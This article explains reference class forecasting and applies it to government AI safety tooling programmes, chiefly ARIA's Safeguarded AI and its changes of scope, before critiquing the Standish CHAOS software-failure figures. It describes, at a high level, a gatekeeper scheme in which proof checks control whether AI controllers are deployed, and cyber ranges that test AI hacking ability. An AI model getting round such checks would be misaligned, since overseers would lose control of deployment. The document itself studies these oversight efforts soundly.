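# Reference class forecasting for the cost and schedule of AI safety engineering programmes

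## How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting predicts what a project will cost, or how long it will take, from the recorded results of similar finished projects, which are called the reference class. The forecaster calculates how far each finished project missed its original estimate, and assumes that the new project's error will fall somewhere in the same spread. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for roads, railways and bridges in 2003 and 2004. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004, and *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists eight other countries whose governments have used it.

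An AI safety engineering programme is a government-funded effort to build tools that make AI systems safer or let people check whether they are safe. The tools might be kits for formal verification, which means using a machine-checked proof to show that software or hardware meets a written specification. They might also be assured software, which comes with evidence that it does what its makers claim. The funder commits money for several years based on a proposal written by people who wanted the money, so it needs an independent estimate of how late the tools will be and how much of the promised work will be delivered. Lateness matters more than usual in this field because a toolkit that arrives two years late may be designed for AI systems that nobody uses any more. No published reference class of finished AI safety programmes seems to exist, so any forecast for such a programme has to use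 records from other kinds of project. Whether that is legitimate depends on how the method works.

### The planning fallacy and the two views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US defence research agency that became a journal paper in 1979. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels of that kind sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information.

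In planning, this habit produces what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many earlier deadlines. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also make the error when they are penalised for guessing low. Another cause is that people underestimate how much small risks add up. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. If ten such problems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent, but few people looking at the list would feel that the plan will probably slip. People who pad the plan tend to add too little because they anchor on the planned figure.

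Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from the details of one's own plan the "internal approach". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls it the inside view. Forecasting from the results of similar past projects is called the outside view. A person can hold both views without noticing that they conflict. Buehler et al. (1994) describe the planning fallacy as a combination of pessimism about plans in general and optimism about the current task.

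The standard example is one Kahneman describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how much longer a full draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own estimate minutes earlier had been as optimistic as the others', said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

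The team carried on anyway. The book took eight more years to finish. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it. Kahneman blames the delay on divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies, which nobody would have included in a plan. He also calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and argues only that a well-chosen reference class provides a rough estimate.

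Fox's answer had two parts, and the first, a 40 per cent chance of never finishing, is easy to overlook. The seven to ten years applied only to teams that finished. A reference class made up only of completed textbooks would have given a fair idea of the delay but no hint of the risk of failure. Research programmes can also be abandoned with little publicity, so any record that starts from finished products may omit failures in the same way.

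### The three steps

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the method in three steps: choose a reference class, build the distribution of its results, and place the new project in that distribution.

The reference class has to be broad enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough to be comparable with the project being forecast. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. All hardback novels would be too mixed a class and the author's earlier books would be too few, so books on the same topic may be the best compromise. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest a minimum of 20 to 30 projects to get started.

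Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare in pounds or dollars, but easier to compare by percentage overrun. A percentage overrun mostly reflects how realistic the planners were, and planners in different fields have a good deal in common. This is the main justification for forecasting an AI safety programme from projects that had nothing to do with AI. The argument is plausible, but how widely it applies is an empirical question.

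For each project in the reference class, the forecaster divides the actual cost by the estimated cost, both in constant prices so that inflation does not count as an overrun. A ratio of 1.0 means the project met its estimate, and 2.0 means it cost twice as much. Dividing actual by estimated duration gives the equivalent ratio for schedule. The forecaster then sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. Half the projects have ratios at or below P50, 80 per cent at or below P80, and 90 per cent at or below P90. The base rate of an outcome, such as a doubling of cost, is the share of projects in the class in which it occurred. In a class of 30 projects, P90 is the 27th ratio, so the forecaster has only three projects from which to estimate the worst tenth of outcomes.

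**Placing the new project.** Write *B* for the new project's own estimate and *r<sub>p</sub>* for the overrun ratio at the chosen level, such as P80. The forecast is

$$\text{forecast}_p = B \times r_p = B \times (1 + u_p)$$

where *u<sub>p</sub>* is the uplift, the percentage that the forecaster adds to the estimate to reach that level. The inside view has not vanished from this formula. The planners' estimate still supplies *B*, and the class supplies the correction and the spread.

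The last step is to adjust the forecast for whether the new project is safer or riskier than its class. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average and moving towards the expert's guess in proportion to the correlation between such guesses and actual results. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, the average for its class is 4,000, and the correlation is about 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the correlation is zero, the forecast is the class average. Flyvbjerg has a simpler rule, which lets planners use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their predecessors did. A planner's feeling that the team is unusually good is not evidence, because most of the earlier teams presumably felt the same way.

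### A railway example

The best-known uplifts come from Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, which he prepared for the UK Department for Transport. His rail class held 46 projects from Europe and North America, three of them British. Here is what the uplifts do to a railway whose planners expect it to cost £1 billion:

| Level | Chance of staying within budget | Uplift | Budget |
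|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 50% | 40% | £1.40 billion |
| P80 | 80% | 57% | £1.57 billion |
| P90 | 90% | 68% | £1.68 billion |
| P95 | 95% | 80% | £1.80 billion |

Adding £400 million to the estimate gives no more than an even chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg thought even these figures were low, because managers whose projects have gone badly have little reason to share their data.

Oxford Global Projects later collected a larger class of 355 rail projects in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), and found a P50 overrun of 19 per cent and a P80 of 60 per cent. The £1 billion railway would now get a budget of £1.19 billion at P50 or £1.6 billion at P80. The P80 barely moved, but the P50 fell by half, so a median from 46 projects is less reliable than its two digits suggest. The mean overrun was 30 per cent, well above the median,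 because the worst projects pull it up. A funder who gave every railway in a large portfolio its P50 budget would therefore expect to run short overall. For schedules, the P50 overrun across 133 projects was 20 per cent and the P80 was 61 per cent, which turns a 48-month plan into 58 or 77 months.

The 2004 uplifts were first used in practice on the Edinburgh tram. The promoter of one of its lines had a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the case for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead, and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. The promoter's final business case for the tram, in December 2007, still allowed only 15 per cent for risk and presented this as a P90 figure, although P90 in the rail class was 68 per cent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier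 put the tram's eventual overrun at 52 per cent in real terms, which is between the P50 and P80 of the 2004 class and ordinary for a railway. One project cannot validate a method, but the 15 per cent allowance was clearly the less plausible of the two forecasts, even on the evidence available at the time.

### Optimism and misrepresentation

Estimates can run low for innocent reasons or for guilty ones. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to underestimate cost and time and to overestimate benefits. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate use of low estimates to win approval or funds. Flyvbjerg and Budzier expect the innocent kind to dominate where political and organisational pressure is weak, and the deliberate kind where it is strong. (Other scholars, as Cantarelli and colleagues recount, put more weight on complexity and plain error than on bias.)

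An uplift corrects for both optimism and deliberate underestimation, because it is based on what past projects actually cost, whatever caused their overruns. Planners who want an accurate forecast have good reason to use one, but competition for funding can discourage them. Flyvbjerg gives the example of a city competing for national rail money, which loses to other cities if it alone corrects its figures. Research teams competing for the same safety budget are probably in much the same position, which is a reason for the funder to apply the same uplift to every proposal rather than wait for applicants to do so.

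### Why the baseline date matters

An overrun is measured against a baseline, which is the estimate of cost, schedule and scope made on a particular date. Choosing a baseline from a different date can change whether a project counts as a failure or a success.

Dutch transport projects show how large the effect is. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) examines 37 of them in two phases. Estimates rose by an average of 19.7 per cent between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, and costs then fell by an average of 4.5 per cent between the start of construction and opening. Estimates had already risen by an average of 63.4 per cent between the first figure and the formal decision. If we chain these averages together as a rough illustration, a project first estimated at €61 million would be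 estimated at €100 million when the government approved it and €120 million when construction started, and would finally cost about €114 million. That final cost is 87 per cent over the first estimate, 14 per cent over the approved one, and slightly under the estimate at the start of construction.

The right baseline depends on what one wants to know. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) measure overrun from the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who made that decision had good information. Their critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when the contract is signed, which usually gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that this baseline is better for judging contractors. A funder deciding whether to pay for a programme is in the decision maker's position, so the estimate at approval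 is the relevant baseline.

People who run projects often want overruns measured from a later date. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) reported the overruns on the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large crossings in Scandinavia. The managers objected that the baseline should be a later budget, from after politicians had approved design changes and the project companies had taken charge. Their objection is understandable, because they had not been responsible for what came before. But replacing the original estimate or scope partway through, known as rebaselining, resets the measured overrun, so a programme that does it often enough can report that it is on budget for its entire life.

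The new project's estimate also has to come from the same stage as the estimates in the class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that British transport guidance broke this rule by applying overruns measured from the final business case to the earlier outline business case, where the risks are larger.

Cost and time can also look fine because the project delivered less than planned. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, the original budget of £545 million was for a line from the airport to Newhaven, to open in 2011. The public inquiry's best estimate was that £835.7 million had been spent on a line that opened in 2014 and ended short of Newhaven, at York Place. The cost ratio alone doesn't account for the missing track. When a funder fixes both the budget and the end date, as research funders commonly do, nearly all of the overrun can consist of undelivered work. The project then ends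 on schedule with an overrun ratio of 1.0, and the failure appears only as a scope shortfall, the part of the promised work left undone. Measuring that shortfall requires a record of what was originally promised.

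## What government AI safety tooling programmes have promised and delivered

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British programme to build tools for proving that AI systems, and the software they write, are safe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and risky research, started it in mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. It is a good test case because ARIA has published its promises at several dates. By December 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts, changed the purpose of another and redefined success. A record of cost and schedule alone would not show these changes, because the budget was the same as in 2024 and the end date was the same as in mid-2025.

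### The original promise

The programme's first director set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He argued that testing an AI system can reveal a problem but can't show that there are none, because testers can try only a finite number of inputs. He wanted a guarantee covering every plausible situation in which the system might run, and he proposed to get it from a "gatekeeper".

People and AI models would together write a mathematical model of the environment where an AI controller would operate, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counted as safe. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the controller harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. An AI model would then search for a proof that the controller met the specification. A formally verified simple program would check the proof, and the controller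 would go into use only if the proof passed. Nobody would need to trust the AI model that found the proof, because a wrong proof would fail the check.

Dalrymple split the work into three parts and attached a demonstration to each:

- **Tooling.** Build the language, the software and the proof checker, in a form that experts in power grids or epidemics could use without being mathematicians.
- **Machine learning.** Adapt frontier models (the most capable ones available) to write the mathematical models and find the proofs, and train a controller that beats uncertified rivals in simulation while staying within proven limits.
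- **Applications.** Get a real organisation to run such a system in production.

By the end of the programme, ARIA would show at least one system that outperformed existing operations in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

He also wrote that success in any one of the three parts would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI. This is reasonable for research, but a forecaster needs to estimate the two outcomes separately. For illustration, if each part had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 88 per cent and the chance of all three would be about 12 per cent.

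ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from June 2025, gave the clearest dates, a year into the programme. Each group was due to hand its work to the next. The theory teams would finish specifying the language in September 2026, the software teams would complete the toolkit in August or September 2027, and the application teams would deliver products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027.

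### The change of direction

The same call offered £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit that would do all the machine-learning work from the start of 2026. Applicants had to bring at least £3.6 million from elsewhere. ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, due on 1 October 2025.

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when he designed the programme. He told two colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, replied, "What if we just stop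 it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was an option, and quickly agreed.

The applications part changed a few months later. According to the 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, ARIA would first pay teams to work out what users needed, then give two to four groups significant funding to apply the new tools. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams had funding for the applications part by April 2025. ARIA let them finish but dropped the second phase, and moved its demonstrations from physical systems such as power grids to cybersecurity. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA again gives the pace of AI progress as the reason. It had designed the applications part when it still seemed possible that developers would keep dangerous AI models off the open market,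 but by 2026 it no longer believed that.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moved the £18 million into tooling and gave as a further reason that governments had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. Her definition of success is looser than the 2024 one. ARIA now has to produce "credible proof points", meaning applications that show AI-assisted verification working on systems that matter, and a toolkit that makes them possible. Power grids and clinical trials are still possible uses, but Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

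The programme lost some of its original scope, but ARIA also broadened the toolkit, which it had designed for controlling physical systems, to cover software, computer hardware and scientific models. There is no obvious unit for measuring the net change.

ARIA also changed the names. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until the cancellation and has meant applications since May 2026. Anyone who checks in 2028 whether ARIA delivered Technical Area 2 will find funded projects under that heading, but not the machine learning work ARIA originally planned.

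### What exists so far

As of December 2026, ARIA can show mostly funded work in progress. For the theory, it planned 10 to 16 awards and up to £3.5 million in the first year, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, and it eventually listed 22 projects. ARIA's *Funded projects* labelled at least seven of them "Closed" by September 2026, a term that covers both projects that finished their work and projects that lost their funding. ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the toolkit software and its user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

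One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and picked out the most promising uses for the tools. ARIA reports that HASH is now working with industrial partners. This is roughly what the first phase was for, but it is still a long way from a company running a proven controller in production.

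The cybersecurity work is newer. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for three to six teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and for one independent team to attack the results. By December the agency was backing eight projects with £22 million. The earliest start date was 1 September, so no team had worked for more than about three months.

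Here is how the milestones of June 2025 stood in early December 2026:

| Due | Milestone | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Machine-learning organisation signs off the requirements for the toolkit | Void: ARIA never funded the organisation |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas | Void: ARIA dropped the second phase |
| September 2026 | Theory teams hand over the full specification of the language | No handover mentioned on ARIA's programme pages |
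| August–September 2027 | Software teams finish the toolkit and pass its maintenance to the machine-learning organisation | Not yet due, but the planned recipient does not exist |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or pilot deployments | Not yet due; ARIA now plans cybersecurity demonstrations |

Three milestones had fallen due, but ARIA's decisions had made two of them meaningless. The third was a specification, which was still needed after the cancellation. The theory teams may well have delivered it without announcing it, or ARIA may have moved the date when it enlarged the toolkit. Until ARIA publishes the specification or a new date, an outsider can't score this milestone as met or missed.

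### How a fixed budget hides an overrun

ARIA fixed both the budget and the end date, so any overrun will take the form of a scope shortfall. A simple calculation shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose that the full promised work would really cost *r* times the budget, and that the funder won't pay more. If the work divides evenly, the team completes about 1/*r* of it, so

$$\text{scope shortfall} = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

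| True cost ÷ budget | Share delivered | Scope shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.6 | 63% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 67% |

To give a sense of scale, this example uses a cost ratio of 1.6, the P80 value from the class of 355 rail projects. At that ratio, a £59 million programme would need about £94 million to deliver everything planned. With only £59 million, it would deliver what its planners had expected to get for £37 million, and its accounts would show an overrun ratio of exactly 1.0.

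Real work does not divide evenly, and this is a bigger problem for a toolkit because each stage depends on the one before. The software teams need the language before they can finish the checker, and the application teams need the checker before they can finish a deployment. Delays therefore accumulate in the final stage, which is the useful one. The plan of June 2025 gave the software teams about a year between receiving the specification and completing the toolkit, and the application teams then had three or four months before the programme closed. If the software had taken a third longer than planned, the application teams would have had no time with the finished version, although starting on earlier versions would have helped. An overrun of a third is not unusual, given that one rail project in five overran its schedule by more than 61 per cent.

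A programme can complete 80 per cent of its tasks and still lose nearly all of its practical value if the missing 20 per cent is deployment. The formula is therefore better read as a lower limit on the loss than as an estimate of it.

Safeguarded AI also shows how quickly the list of promised work can change. Even before the cancellation, Dalrymple had revised his thesis to let the machine-learning team use estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit, where he had previously asked for firm bounds on the probability of harm. That may have been sensible, since firm bounds are very hard to prove for complicated systems, but it was a weaker promise. Three baselines are now available, and each gives a different result:

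- Against the thesis of 2024, ARIA has abandoned the machine-learning demonstration and replaced the production deployment.
- Against the milestones of June 2025, two are void, one is unconfirmed and two are still to come.
- Against the thesis of May 2026, nothing is late, because the only fixed delivery date is the end of 2027.

A funder who wants to know how reliable such proposals are at approval can use the 2024 thesis for scope, but has no equally good source for dates. The best available are the milestones of June 2025, which ARIA wrote when the programme was already a year old. Estimates made later tend to produce smaller overruns, as the Dutch transport projects showed.

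The cybersecurity teams will routinely change their baseline. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attackers and one for choosing the next target with ARIA. At most eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so a team could change its target seven times. This is a good way to run research when the abilities of AI models change every few months, and a fixed list of targets from 2026 would probably look unambitious by 2027. But a team could also meet every target and never attempt the harder system it described in its application. ARIA asks applicants to name an ambitious first target and plausible later ones, and those original lists are the baseline worth keeping.

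### Was the change justified?

If a researcher in 2030 added Safeguarded AI to a database of finished programmes, the row would show a budget ratio of 1.0, a schedule ratio of 1.0 and a machine-learning controller that nobody delivered. The row would be the same whether ARIA had wisely avoided paying for something that was about to become cheap or had looked for a competent team and found none.

The evidence for the first explanation is fairly good. Dalrymple based his decision on a trend across four or five models, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had independently found the same trend. ARIA stopped before spending the £18 million and publicly explained why within two months. Most importantly, Dalrymple made a prediction that outsiders can check: AI companies would soon develop many of the missing abilities without ARIA's help. Less than a year later, Anthropic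 reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

This supports Dalrymple's view on the search for proofs, but he cancelled other work too. The machine-learning team was also supposed to model uncertain physical environments and train controllers that could pass the check. Proving that a library handles its memory safely is a different problem from proving that a neural network will keep a power grid stable, so success at the first is only weak evidence that the second will be solved by default.

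Another possible explanation is that the applicants were too weak. In 2024 Dalrymple was still unsure whether ARIA would attract strong enough participants for the machine-learning part, and a year and a half later he expected to choose none of the applicants. He attributed this to the falling value of the work, not to their quality. He may be right, but people who run programmes generally prefer to describe a cancellation as a change of strategy, often sincerely, and ARIA has not published the applications.

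It is harder to argue that nothing was lost when ARIA changed the applications part. ARIA argues that cybersecurity had become more urgent, which is plausible, but that doesn't mean anyone else was about to demonstrate a proven controller on an electricity grid. A funder who wanted that demonstration in 2024 will not get it from this programme unless ARIA returns to the subject, so the change should be recorded as a scope shortfall even if ARIA made the right decision.

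How a forecast should count a justified cancellation depends on what the funder wants to know. It counts as non-delivery if the funder is asking whether the promised tool will arrive. If the funder wants to know whether the money will produce something useful, the replacement work counts too. Leaving justified changes out of the reference class altogether would be a mistake. Almost every cancelled project has a respectable reason for its cancellation, so the remaining class would consist mainly of projects that went well.

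### Other programmes

The nearest private equivalent was Superalignment, a team that OpenAI announced in July 2023 and gave four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left, OpenAI dissolved it and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. The team had existed for about ten of its planned 48 months. It had published research, including work on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, but OpenAI abandoned the goal it had announced for the team. An overrun ratio can't express this outcome, so Superalignment belongs with the textbook teams in Kahneman's story that never finished.

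Work on European technical standards for AI has run late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that companies would use to comply with the AI Act, then a draft law, by 30 April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they announced emergency measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Even on that revised plan, work scheduled for 23 months would take about 43, an overrun ratio of 1.9. The Commission could not accept half the standards and close the project, because companies needed them to comply with the law, so the schedule slipped instead. Writing standards by committee is different from building software, and one case is not enough to estimate a typical overrun. But it suggests that Safeguarded AI's schedule ratio of 1.0 reflects how ARIA funds research as much as how well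 anyone planned the programme.

A tool can also lose its value almost as soon as it is delivered. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well models can hack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built so far. The result showed what those models can do, which is the purpose of the test, but a test that the best models pass can't measure how much better the next ones are. Judged only on cost, schedule and scope, the range would count as a complete success, so funders of AI safety tools also need to ask how long each tool will stay useful.

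Some programmes award many separate research grants instead of building a single product. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15 million, is one. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which funds research on how AI agents can deal with each other safely, is similar but larger. Almeida (2026), in *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research*, puts its budget at nearly £50 million, with grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting three to 18 months. Proposals for the first round were due in March 2026, so the longest of those projects will probably end in late 2027 or early 2028. Small projects with separate budgets and end dates suit a reference class much better than one large programme that keeps changing. If ARIA published what each team had promised and delivered, Scaling Trust could supply many of the 20 to 30 finished cases a forecaster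 needs to start.

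## The Standish figures on software project failure

Until ARIA or another funder publishes such records, a forecaster has to use records from ordinary software projects. The best-known figures come from the Standish Group, a Boston research firm that has published its CHAOS reports since the mid-1990s. These figures are a poor base rate because outsiders can't check how Standish chose its cases and because its definition of success penalises accurate estimates.

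### What the CHAOS reports count

For the first report, The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), the firm surveyed 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications, or about 23 each. It sorted the projects into three groups:

- **Successful** (16.2 per cent): on time, on budget and with every feature originally specified.
- **Challenged** (52.7 per cent): in use, but late, over budget and with fewer features than planned.
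- **Impaired**, later renamed "failed" (31.1 per cent): cancelled during development.

These definitions leave a gap, since a project that was on time and on budget but lacked one feature fits none of them. Standish presumably counted such projects as challenged. Challenged projects delivered 61 per cent of their planned features on average. Few other surveys measure scope, so this figure would be useful for research programmes with fixed budgets if anyone could verify it.

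Later reports were less gloomy:

| Year | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| 2006 | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| 2011 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 2013 | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| 2015 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 2015, new definition | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| 2020 | 31% | 50% | 19% |

The two rows for 2015 describe the same projects under different definitions of success. The Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) replaced delivery of the planned features with customer satisfaction as a criterion for success, which lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. The definition of "failed" also changed, and by 2006 it included projects that were finished but never used, so the failure rate is no longer a cancellation rate.

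The newest edition seems to be *CHAOS 2020: Beyond Infinity*. The last row of the table gives its headline figures as reported in OpenCommons' *CHAOS Report on IT Project Outcomes*, a wiki page with errors elsewhere. *Endless Modernization* (Johnson and Mulder, 2020) uses the same database and reports that 26 per cent of projects to develop software from scratch were successful, 54 per cent were challenged and 20 per cent failed. This category is the closest to a new verification toolkit. Arcidiacono (2026) reviewed data from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that success rates had stagnated.

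Outcomes vary far more with project size than from year to year. In the 2015 report, 61 per cent of small projects succeeded and 7 per cent failed, while 6 per cent of the largest projects succeeded and 43 per cent failed.

### The 189 per cent overrun

The most quoted Standish figure from 1994 is an average cost overrun of 189 per cent. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, found that Standish had described it inconsistently, in one place as an overrun of 189 per cent (2.89 times the estimate) and in another as a final cost of 189 per cent of the estimate (1.89 times). They sampled 50 web documents that used the figure and found that half used the first reading and half the second.

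Details in the original report show that the right ratio of final cost to estimate is almost certainly 1.89. According to the report's text, almost a third of the projects had cost overruns of "150 to 200%", but in its table only 10.2 per cent had overruns between 101 and 200 per cent, and 29.6 per cent had overruns between 51 and 100 per cent. The text and the table agree only if "150 to 200%" means the final cost as a share of the estimate. Jørgensen and Moløkken also calculated an average overrun of about 89 per cent from the table. For the average overrun to be 189 per cent, the worst 4.4 per cent of projects would have had to overrun by more than 1,900 per cent on average, even if every other project was at the top of its band.

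An average of 89 per cent is still high. It leaves out the successful projects, but including them with no overrun would only lower it to about 75 per cent. Jørgensen and Moløkken found three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992, two American and one Canadian, with average overruns of 33 or 34 per cent. The difference may be partly because Standish's table has no category for projects that cost less than planned. Such projects are fairly common (15 per cent in one British survey), and counting them as zero raises the average.

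Standish's own average overrun then fell to 142 per cent in 1996, 69 per cent in 1998, 45 per cent in 2000 and 43 per cent in 2002. Software teams are unlikely to have halved their overruns between 1996 and 1998, so the sample or the method probably changed. According to InfoQ, Standish left its 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated why failures had risen to 40 per cent as overruns fell.

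The inflated figure has done some harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a report that excused a project for costing about two and a half times its estimate, on the grounds that the industry average was worse.

### How Standish chose its projects

Jørgensen and Moløkken found a later Standish publication that may explain the high numbers. In it, the firm described contacting a random sample of top IT executives in 1994 and "asking them to share failure stories". If that account is accurate, the survey can't measure how common failure was. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it selected projects, the firm replied that telling them would be like giving away its business.

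Jim Johnson, Standish's founder, rejected the criticism in an interview with Hartmann, *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*. He said that Standish did not ask for failed projects, and that the first study was a mass mailing, "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level". But a low response rate makes a sample less trustworthy, because the executives who reply may differ from those who don't. Johnson also said that Standish pays respondents so that it does not hear only from people who want to influence the study, and that companies share their data only because nobody outside Standish will see it. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names, but Standish could still publish its definitions and response rates.

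Johnson and Mulder (2016) announced in *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects* that universities in a new consortium would be able to use Standish's database, which had been secret for 22 years. One of the resulting studies suggests that the selection problem is worse than it had seemed.

*Increase the success of Governmental IT-projects*, by Gaikema, Donkersloot and colleagues, including Johnson, compared Dutch projects with the Standish database. Standish's adjudicators excluded 30 small projects because their success rate of almost 95 per cent seemed unrealistic. Interviews then suggested that the results were real, and that the organisation that ran the projects had done well by following Standish's advice. The team still defended the exclusion, arguing that such an organisation would pollute the data. A reference class has to include projects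 even when there is a good reason for their success or cancellation. If reviewers remove results that look too good, the database will tend to confirm what they already believe.

The same study reported that 75 per cent of 90 small projects and 10 per cent of 20 large government projects had succeeded. The team gave the average as 43 per cent, close to the 45 per cent in the CHAOS data. But 43 per cent is the midpoint of the two rates, unweighted by sample size. Across all 110 projects, the success rate was about 63 per cent.

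### Why accurate forecasters score badly

Standish's definition of success was also flawed, and better sampling would not have fixed it. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef applied the definition to forecasts from 1,211 real projects. One organisation forecast both cost and functionality accurately but scored 35 per cent success on the two combined, while another that routinely padded its budgets scored 67 per cent on cost.

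This happens because the definition checks only which side of the estimate a project falls on. Write *r*<sub>cost</sub> and *r*<sub>time</sub> for the overrun ratios and *f* for the functionality delivered divided by the functionality promised. The original success rate is then

$$P(r_{\text{cost}} \le 1,\; r_{\text{time}} \le 1,\; f \ge 1)$$

Suppose that a team's estimates are unbiased, so that half its projects cost no more than estimated, half finish on time and half deliver at least the promised functionality. If the three outcomes are independent, an eighth of the projects, or 12.5 per cent, pass all three tests. This is not far below the 16 per cent that Standish described as chaos in 1994. The size of the errors does not affect the score, so a team that misses by 1 per cent scores the same as one that misses by 100 per cent. Adding a large margin to every budget raises the score but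 makes the forecasts worse.

Johnson told Hartmann that Standish had to watch for inflated budgets, and that it asked how "a reasonable person" would categorise each project. devcatharsis' *One more study, the same old facts* (2007) quotes his guess that the 3 per cent of projects over $10 million that succeeded did so because they had overestimated their budgets. When Eveleens and Verhoef sent Standish their results, Johnson replied that readers should treat everything in Standish's reports as the firm's opinion and use it at their own risk.

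The "reasonable person" test may explain why the results in the 2015 report overlap so much. Over five years, 44 per cent of projects passed on budget, 40 per cent on time and 56 per cent on scope. About 38 per cent passed all three tests, which is roughly 95 per cent of those that passed on time. Some overlap is natural, because badly run projects tend to go wrong in several ways. But teams often cut features to meet a deadline, and their projects would then pass on time and fail on scope. An overlap this large suggests that people judged each project as a whole and then filled in the separate scores to match.

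The bigger problem for forecasters is that a success rate gives only one point on the distribution. It shows what share of projects had ratios of 1.0 or less but not how far the others went over, so forecasters can't calculate a P80 uplift from it. Calculating that uplift requires individual cost ratios, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues have collected for a much larger set of IT projects.

### The 13 per cent claim

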